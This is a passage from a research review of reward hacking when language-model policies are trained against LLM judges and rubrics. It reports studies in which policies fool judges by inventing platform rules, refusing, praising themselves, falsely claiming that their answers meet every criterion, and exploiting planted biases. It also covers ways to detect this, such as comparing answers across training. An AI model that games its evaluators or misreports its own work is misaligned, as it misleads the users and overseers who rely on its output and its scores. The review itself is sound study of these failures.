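| 8B, reasoning, low-effort traces | 79.9 | Worse hacking than with medium effort |

For the rubric test, gpt-oss-120b wrote criteria for each prompt, and the judge was given them both when it learned to score and when it was used to train the policies. The judge gave one overall score rather than a verdict on each criterion. With the rubrics, it agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, but the policies trained against it still hacked it.

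This comparison keeps the judge model, policies and prompts the same, so it bears directly on the dispute about rubrics. It gives neither side much support, because the rubrics didn't prevent hacking and there is no sign that they made it much worse by giving the policy a target. Liu and colleagues never gave rubrics to a reasoning judge. Criteria drawn from the user's real request might have helped such a judge notice that an answer had made up its own criteria.

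The judges trained without traces learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for matching gpt-oss-120b's scores. They wrote out their reasoning, and the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the one trained on traces. But policies trained against these judges got high scores only from those same judges, as also happened with non-reasoning judges. So reasoning before the verdict wasn't enough to produce the rising scores.

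Three of the judges had nearly the same agreement, about 86, but led to different results. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained on high-effort traces produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated increasingly highly. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained without traces led to hacking, and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on medium-effort traces had results between these two. Agreement on fixed answers is a poor predictor of how a judge behaves once a policy starts producing unusual ones.

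More reasoning helped. Policies trained on the low-effort judge reached high training rewards sooner and hacked more severely. That judge wrote an average of 43 tokens before its score, compared with 200 for the medium-effort judge and 982 for the high-effort judge. The researchers had removed training examples on which gpt-oss-120b gave a different score at low or medium effort than at high effort, so the judges weren't just learning from worse labels. But this left fewer examples for low effort, about 125,000 instead of 164,000.

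Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge with no extra training, soon gave the policies higher scores, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved little.

### Robust judges or good copies

These results could mean that reasoning made the reward robust. On this reading, a reasoning judge detects tricks that fool a non-reasoning one, so policies trained against it have to improve in ways that a stronger judge would also score highly. Both the benefit of longer reasoning and the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges fit this explanation.

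The other reading is that the traces made the training judge a better copy of gpt-oss-120b, including its weaknesses. If the policy exploits a weakness that only the training judge has, the reference scores fall and the hacking is obvious, but if the reference judge shares the weakness, both scores rise. The traces may have removed many of the weaknesses unique to the training judge and left the shared ones.

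This second reading explains more of the results, including why reasoning without traces failed and why the high scores went to refusals that no user would want. It also offers another possible explanation for the benefit of longer reasoning. Gpt-oss-120b at high effort gave the final scores, so a judge trained on high-effort traces was the closest match to the final judge.

The experiment can't rule out that the judges also learned to judge better from the traces. The traces came from a much larger model, and some of what the judges learned from them was probably sound. The reference scores rose slowly before the late jump, and part of that rise could be real improvement. The published example comes from step 1,100, after the jump had begun.

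In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) got nearly the opposite result with a different kind of reference judge, a Qwen3-32B model trained to predict, without reasoning, which of two stories Reddit users had voted for. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, some with reasoning and some without, then used these judges to train policies to write stories. The reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, without reasoning traces to copy.

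At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than non-reasoning judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the reference judge rated the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge higher. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges led by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

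In this study the reference judge didn't reason, and the non-reasoning judges did better than the reasoning ones. That makes sense if what matters is how closely a judge resembles the reference judge. If reasoning alone made a reward robust, the reasoning judges should have won here too. Raychev and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they didn't test, that the reference judge and the non-reasoning judges may fall back on the same built-in preferences when scoring unfamiliar stories.

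A small follow-up is consistent with that explanation. A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from both kinds of training and preferred those from training against non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. High reference scores also didn't mean varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained without reasoning opened with the same line.

The two studies can't settle the matter because they used different tasks and different methods of training both the judges and the policies. Raychev and colleagues also trained their two kinds of judge with different methods, so they don't attribute the gap to reasoning itself. Even so, together the studies are better evidence for copying than for a general protective effect of reasoning.

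### Exploits that work on other judges

If the Llama policy had only learned the quirks of gpt-oss-120b, a different judge should have marked its answers down. GPT-4.1 didn't, but it also comes from OpenAI and may share some of the same weaknesses. If the researchers had relied on Arena-Hard instead of reading the answers, GPT-4.1's scores would have seemed to confirm the improvement.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied this kind of transfer in maths, where the correct answers are known. A Qwen3-4B model solved grade-school problems, judged its own solutions, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. The format left it little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds, the share of solutions it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

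Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong solutions:

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

These solutions contained no invented rules or notes to the judge. They were tidy and slightly shorter than before, with mistakes in the arithmetic. The table shows the mildest of three runs, and the average for the three-judge panel was 65%. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward didn't help, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, went from accepting 56% of the policy's wrong solutions to accepting 85%.

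The gap between what the judge reports and the truth is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected).

The gap between the judge's score and the policy's accuracy can't be larger than 1 − accuracy, so a policy that makes few mistakes has little to gain from exploiting the judge. When Zhou let the policy reason and its accuracy was already about 84%, the gap after training was only 9 points, compared with 74 points in the main experiment. Such exploits can therefore raise the score most on tasks that the policy can't do well.

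The order of the judge's reasoning made a large difference. When told to recompute the answer and reject the solution if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong solutions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the policy's solution was visible throughout. The judge could solve the problems in both cases, but the finished solution misled it when it didn't write down its own answer first.

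Writing its own answer first may also have helped GPT-4.1 against the refusals. Arena-Hard tells the judge to do this for hard prompts but not for creative writing, and the refusing policy scored 39.1% on hard prompts and 89.6% on creative writing. The hard prompts also have a stronger baseline model, o3-mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the instruction may not be the reason. It clearly didn't stop the pairwise policy. Unlike a solution to a maths problem, a response to an open-ended request can mislead the judge about the request itself, even when the judge writes its own answer.

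These results weaken a common check on whether a policy has really improved, which is to score it again with a different judge. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), for example, scores its policies with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, repeats the evaluation with GPT-4.1 on four benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, and concludes that the gains don't depend on the choice of judge. The gains may well be real, but agreement between judges can't establish that unless someone also reads the answers. The refusing Llama policy also scored well with two different judges, and the wrong maths solutions fooled judges from three families.

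### How far the results extend

All the training judges in the main experiment were Qwen3 models, but model families can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. Wang compared three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters against the same small policy. By the end of training, the share fooled was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.85 for OLMo-2. Differences that large could easily change how soon a policy starts hacking a judge, or which exploit it finds first.

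The policies deceived two judges from 2025, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Tests on fixed answers show that stronger models released since then are much better at ignoring simple notes addressed to the evaluator. But the notes in those tests were written in advance, while the Llama policy had over a thousand training steps to find something that worked.

The experiment also lacks any direct measure of quality, because its gold standard is a model. The refusals are obviously bad answers. The pairwise policy did attempt the task, and without human ratings it is harder to say how good its answers were apart from the invented requirements.

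The deception was also clearest in one of the three policies, Llama, which produced all the published examples of invented rules and requirements. Training against the reasoning judges raised the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies too, but Liu and colleagues report that neither performed as well as the Llama policy. They attribute this to differences between the starting models.

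## Training policies on rubrics and checking them with stronger judges

When Liu and colleagues gave a judge rubrics, it returned only one overall score. In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used judges that gave a verdict on each criterion. This let them check whether each verdict was right, and then whether a policy that met more criteria wrote better answers.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

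They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), a collection that language models generated automatically. Every criterion had a positive weight, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria credited, as in the chest-pain example.

In each subject, one policy was trained with a weak judge, gpt-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their reference judge. All other settings were the same. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed the reference panel here. The panel graded the same answers as the training judges, with the same rubrics and instructions.

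Before training, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the majority verdict of the panel.

| Judge and subject | Agrees with panel | Credits a criterion the panel rejects | Rejects a criterion the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
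| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The weak judge gave too much credit more often than too little, especially in science. A policy can exploit excess credit because it rewards bad answers. Giving too little credit only slows training, by withholding reward for good work.

The instructions asked both judges to explain in writing why the answer did or didn't meet the criterion, then answer true or false. So gpt-4o-mini gave a reason every time it awarded credit, although it isn't a reasoning model. Comparing the judges therefore can't show what explanations add. It also can't isolate the effect of gpt-oss-120b's lengthy reasoning before it answers, because gpt-oss-120b may also be the more capable model.

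### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 questions it hadn't trained on. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited at that check but had not credited at the one before, because these show what training has just taught. They then calculated

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria).

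Suppose that at step 100 the judge credits the chest-pain answer with advising rest and fluids, and at step 125 it credits all five criteria. The new ones are the emergency advice, with a weight of 5, and the follow-up appointment and disclaimer, with weights of 2 each, for a total of 9. The answer says only that chest pain can be serious, so all three panel models reject the emergency-advice criterion. Two of them also reject the follow-up appointment, and all three accept the disclaimer. The exploitation rate counts only criteria that all three models reject, so it is 5/9, or 56%. If two rejections were enough, it would be 7/9, or 78%.

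| Subject | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the policies had learned to get from the weak judge was credit that no panel model would give. The rate under the strong judge was much lower and showed no upward trend.

Training with the weak judge still improved the policies for a while. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and stayed about there. This is closer to a stall than to the collapse into refusals that Liu and colleagues found, but a developer who saw only the training reward would have missed it.

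Part of the rise in the exploitation rate could come from how it is measured. A criterion counts as newly credited whenever the judge withdraws credit for it at one check and restores it at the next. Once a policy stops making real progress, these borderline verdicts make up a larger share of the new credits, and the panel is likely to reject more of them.

HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, are separate evidence that the medical policy trained with the weak judge itself got worse. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell by about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and had barely fallen by step 450.

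The researchers repeated the weak-judge run in medicine with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had likewise found that a larger policy didn't exploit its reward model more.

### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's explanations, then wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped these sentences into three types. The examples below are invented and involve a patient starting a new blood-pressure drug.

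| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says to stand up slowly and explains why | "Stand up slowly from a chair or bed." |
| Implied content | 34.6% | Says not to drive until any dizziness has passed | "You may feel dizzy at first, so take care." |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | Says that ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect | "Some painkillers can upset your stomach." |

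The answer in the first row meets half of the criterion. A sensible reader might conclude from the second answer that driving is a bad idea, but the answer doesn't state this. The third answer is about painkillers and side effects, so it is on topic, but it makes a different claim.

Better instructions don't seem to be enough to prevent such errors. The grading prompt told the judges to return true only if the answer met every part of a criterion, but the most common mistake was still giving credit when an answer met only some of the parts. The explanations didn't prevent this either.

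The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and these proportions hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. That may be right, but the method favours similar results. GPT-5.4 was told to leave out the subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each failure, which removes many of the details in which two judges might differ.

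These errors fit the idea that policies write to the stated criteria. A vague sentence about dizziness earns credit because it resembles the criterion about driving. None of the three types of error resembles the invented platform rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b in Liu and colleagues' experiment, possibly because a refusal contains none of the specific facts these rubrics ask for and would have to fool the judge on nearly every item.

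### Whether the panel is right

All of these rates depend on the panel. To test it, the researchers used answers that medical and science experts had graded, covering 100 questions and about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement with the experts using macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100. It averages a grader's accuracy at identifying passes and at identifying fails, so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

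The three panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. Their unanimous rejections, on which the exploitation rate depends, scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. Experts also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranges from 57 to 73 on the same scale, depending on the theme. The panel therefore seems to be about as good as a human grader.

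Measured against the experts' verdicts, the strong training judge did as well as the models checking it, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. So some of the panel's unanimous rejections, which covered 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits, may have been mistakes. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the finding that it is worse doesn't depend on the panel.

The graded answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against any of these judges. The test shows that the panel can grade ordinary answers, but a policy trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a judge may write answers that are harder to grade.

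### Answers that grade themselves

In earlier work, policies satisfied a rubric judge in a cruder way, by opening with praise for the user's question or by praising their own answers. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that policies quickly learned to exploit particular criteria in early training runs. They found these two recurring patterns by examining answers with unusually high rewards, then built a filter that gave a score of zero to any answer containing either one. After that, training was stable for longer.

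In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same behavior when they trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the judge accepted them. The researchers trained a better judge on human verdicts and added two criteria to every rubric, one for whether the answer was free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one for whether it was complete. They report that this fully solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples, not rates.

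A written criterion could fix the problem, which is a point in favour of stating criteria. But a similar rule didn't stop the Llama policy in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The best figures come from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of preparing a policy before rubric training. In one version, the policy first learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model that had the rubric in its prompt. It then trained on rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B, which returned only true or false for each criterion.

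After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of this policy's answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own merits. When one question asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy claimed that its answer presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. Another policy answered the same question with formulas and scored 0.648.

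Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to credit such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and a separate check of the quotations removed only another 0.018. So Qwen3-32B could detect most of the empty claims, but it hadn't done so under its original instructions.

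The other policy rarely graded itself. The search flagged 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its average only from 0.894 to 0.889. It had also learned from a larger model that could see the rubric, but it wrote its own answers and learned which next words the larger model gave a high probability. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's complete answers contained some claims of compliance, which the first policy copied and the rewards then made more common.

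If so, a policy can learn to address the rubric indirectly, from examples written by a model that had read it. The examples also seem to affect which exploit develops. In another run, the larger model was told to give a complete answer instead of maximizing the score. The policy trained on those answers learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" without providing one, and the judge again gave full marks.

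### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

Even if a judge caught every one of these errors, the rubric might still contain the wrong criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this mainly with the medical policy trained on the strong judge, where judge errors were fewest. The three panel models compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

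Leaving out ties, both methods had a majority-vote winner on the same 432 questions. On 304 of them, judgement with the rubric favoured the trained policy, while judgement without it favoured the untrained one.

Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
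| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three models judged that completeness had improved and overall quality had fallen. With GPT-5.4 as the only rater, overall quality had fallen in all four trained policies, but by less in those trained with the strong judge. The drop was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even the best of the four, the science policy trained with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons.

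The judges without a rubric still had stated criteria. Their instructions defined the qualities in the table and placed special emphasis on factual correctness. The judges were also supposed to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers fit the longer, less accurate kind quite well, so the instructions may have tilted the result towards the untrained model.

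The scale for factual correctness also matters because it counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5 and one with five or more false claims gets a 1, so an answer three times as long would get a lower mark even if the same proportion of its claims were true. The comparison is in effect between two lists of criteria, one of which penalizes false and unnecessary text much more than the other. Most patients would probably prefer the stricter list, but no patients or doctors rated these answers.

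Other evidence is mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two other models judged medical answers without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model's answers to the rubric-trained model's, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But the judges disagreed about science answers, and both preferred the rubric-trained model in dialogue and writing.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, and machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the untrained model's for 70% of research goals. Two features of the training may explain why it went better. The final plan had a strict length limit, because early runs had produced much longer plans. A plan also got credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part violated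 none of seven general guidelines, which covered overlooked flaws, vague proposals, cost and ethics.

### Things to include and things to avoid

In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content made up only 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. These figures come from using a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 questions by what a judge must check.

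The table shows how often the answers met each kind of criterion before and after training.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
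| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Disclaimers improved the most, by 35 points, and specific statements by less than 13, as the argument about easy items predicts. But when each gain is multiplied by its share of the weight, disclaimers added about 3 points to the total score and specific statements about 6. Much of the reward therefore came from content that the rubric's author had good reason to want.

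The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and they contained more factual claims, including more wrong ones. To see whether these changes went together, the researchers took answers to the same question from eight points in training and measured

adjusted value = value at this point in training − average value for this question.

Without this adjustment, question difficulty would hide the pattern, because answers to hard questions meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. With it, answers that met more of the criteria for things to include tended to be longer (correlation 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more wrong claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong showed no correlation (−0.01). So the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

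These results are correlational. Length, claims and rubric scores all changed as training went on, and subtracting each question's average doesn't remove that common trend, so anything else that training changed would correlate with them too. The researchers didn't train policies on rubrics with a different balance, such as rubrics with added criteria that penalize errors, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the decline. The decline could also come from adding up separate points, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues, or from using the same list at every step, which *Rubric Dropout* changes. The researchers also trained each policy only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

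HealthBench's physicians wrote more balanced rubrics, with 76.1% of the weight on things to include and 22.5% on things to avoid. On its questions, the trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original questions. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with the better balance. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges gave these ratings without them, so the balance can't explain the smaller fall in quality. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers to these questions grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

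### What a policy absorbs from a rubric it never had

The panel is expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They wrote the rubric into the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and then calculated how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. They call the difference the self-internalization gap:

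gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative, because a policy is more likely to write these answers when it has the rubric. If its typical probability for each token is 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it, the gap is log 0.45 − log 0.60, or −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09. The closer the gap is to zero, the more the policy writes as it would with the rubric.

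In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, while the training reward kept rising until the end or nearly so. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking throughout. The researchers also checked that the gap wasn't shrinking because the answers written with the rubric had become worse. The panel's score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

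Length doesn't explain the pattern either. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, yet the gap stalled with the weak judge.

The shrinking gap is direct evidence that scores alone can move a policy towards criteria it never received. The 300 questions were not in its training set, so it couldn't have memorized what their rubrics reward. It must have learned something more general, such as that medical answers should cover many specific points and include a disclaimer. A policy that had only learned to write fuller medical answers would produce the same result, so the result doesn't show that the policy could list the criteria.

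The policy trained with the weak judge also learned only a small part of what the rubric contains. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric in its prompt, the trained policy never scored above 0.38, even after hundreds of training steps.

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, found a similar difference in four small Qwen models, whose scores rose by 31 to 46 points when they had the rubric. The researchers used this difference to build a training method that needs no judge. One copy of the model has the rubric in its prompt, and a second copy without the rubric learns to match the first copy's next-token predictions. This raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, about the same as training with gpt-4o-mini as the judge (5.9 and 4.5).

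With Qwen2.5-7B, the answers at the method's best point were only about half as long as those from training with the judge. Both policies learned from the same rubrics, so the rubrics' long lists of things to include don't fully explain the length of the judge-trained answers. Some of that length probably came from optimizing against a judge that gives credit too easily. However, Rezaei and colleagues measured quality only with rubrics, so it isn't clear whether the shorter answers would also be rated better without a rubric.

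The self-internalization gap has a similar limitation. It compares what a policy writes with what the same policy would write to satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect omissions in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still shrinking at the end of training, even though the panel, judging without the rubric, considered that policy's answers worse than the untrained model's.

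## Planting known biases in a judge to see which ones a policy finds

After rubric training, a policy's answers may be longer, tidier, more confident and fuller of disclaimers. Some of these changes raise the reward and others are side effects, and it is hard to tell which are which. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a known preference to the judge and checking whether the policy finds it.

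### Why ordinary training runs can't identify the exploit

Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + biases + noise.

An ordinary training run records the judge's score but not the true quality of every answer. The biases are also hard to separate, since an answer that includes self-praise is longer and sounds more confident. The judge's rationales can't settle which bias raised the score, because they often omit what influenced it.

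Even a yes-or-no reward has this problem. If a checker accepts a share p of the answers, and a share q of those accepted are wrong, then

true correctness = p(1 − q).

Suppose p rises from 60% to 80% during training. Correctness rises from 54% to 72% if q stays at 10%, but falls to 48% if q grows to 40%. The developer sees the same rise in reward either way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this by matching one network's training record with three different rules for which answers are correct.

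### One planted preference at a time

Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment in which the reward is

reward = clean judge's rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the planted feature appears, 0 if not).

The clean judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scores the answer against its rubric from 0 to 1. A second copy of the same model checks only for the planted feature. An answer that scores 0.6 on the rubric gets 1.1 with the feature, more than the 1 that a perfect answer gets without it.

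The "clean" score contains no bonus, but the judge may still have biases of its own. When two of the researchers graded a sample of answers with the same rubrics, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In each run, the judge favoured one planted feature, which could be certain words (such as "empower" on VerInstruct), a kindly tone with blessings or reassurance, self-praise, or a rigid format such as exactly three headed sections.

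The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
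| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | – |

Most of these dates barely change with the exact thresholds, but the date for the format run could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. In all six runs with hacking, the reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two policies rarely produced the feature on those tasks and would have needed much longer to find it.

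### How soon a policy finds a bias

Wang and colleagues call this a bias's discoverability, and they explain it by how often the feature accompanies good answers early in training. They measure this with the odds ratio in the table:

odds ratio = (odds that a good answer has the feature) ÷ (odds that a poor answer has it).

The answers come from the first 60 steps, and an answer counts as good if the clean judge scores it above 0.5. Suppose 20 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 poor ones praise themselves. The odds of self-praise are then 20/80, or 0.25, for good answers and 30/70, or 0.43, for poor ones. The odds ratio is 0.58, close to the actual figure for self-praise on HealthBench. A ratio of 1 would mean no association between self-praise and answer quality.

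Within each dataset, a higher ratio went with an earlier start. The proposed reason is that training towards good answers also reinforces features that tend to appear in them, but not features that mostly appear in poor answers.

This probably explains only part of the delay. In the example, 40% of the self-praising answers are good, compared with 53% of the others. That gap is small next to a bonus worth half of the clean judge's scale, so self-praise should still raise the policy's reward as soon as the policy tries it. A delay of more than 450 steps is easier to explain if the policy hardly ever tried self-praise, which the odds ratio can't show because it doesn't measure how common a feature is.

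Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start earlier, at step 70 instead of 133 for certain words on HealthBench, and at step 262 instead of 316 for format on VerInstruct. The paper reports that the link with the odds ratio held at every bonus size, but these two settings don't support that. At both bonus sizes, the policy found the words much sooner than the format, even though the words had a lower odds ratio (0.79 compared with 0.88 at a bonus of 0.3). The settings come from different datasets, so the odds ratio may still be useful for comparing features on the same task.

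*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that a word's frequency and associations both matter when a checker wrongly rewards it. The study trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that accepted correct answers and any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions. When it was "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. The resulting accuracies were 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards.

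Egashira and colleagues then tried many short phrases and measured each one's

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers that contain the phrase,

where the true advantage is the one that a correct checker would have given. Rewarding a common phrase that went with wrong answers made performance collapse. A rare phrase of that kind usually faded away, while a rare phrase that went with right answers could spread along with them.

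Self-praise in CHERRL was associated with poorer answers but spread anyway. This may be because CHERRL gives its bonus to good and bad answers alike, so the incentive remains however good the policy becomes. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues' checker already gives a correct sum full marks, so adding the phrase gains nothing.

### How fast the exploit spreads

Once hacking began in CHERRL, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the format run. To find out why, the researchers explicitly asked the untrained policy for each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the tone 99% of the time and the self-praise 95% of the time, but the format only 66% of the time.

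Wang and colleagues conclude that a bias's exploitability, meaning how fast a policy can spread an exploit after finding it, depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. The size of the bonus had little effect. The format's share of answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This account is plausible, but it rests on one feature that was hard to produce.

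### What the hacking cost

The researchers then tested the policies on the skill they had trained for. IFBench is a separate test of instruction-following.

| Training reward | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | No hacking |
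| Bonus for tone | No hacking | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both tests, although the policies found it last. The medical policies that exploited words or tone still scored slightly higher than the untrained model, so training can improve a policy a little even when the policy hacks the reward.

Scores on Arena-Hard hardly reflected any of this. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores to some of the same things the planted bias rewards.

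The hacking was easier to detect by comparing answers from different stages of training. The researchers gave an AI agent the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from each run, but not the clean scores or the planted preference. The agent looked for habits that were rare early in training and common later. It detected the hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which examined a few answers from one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

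### Predicting the exploit before training

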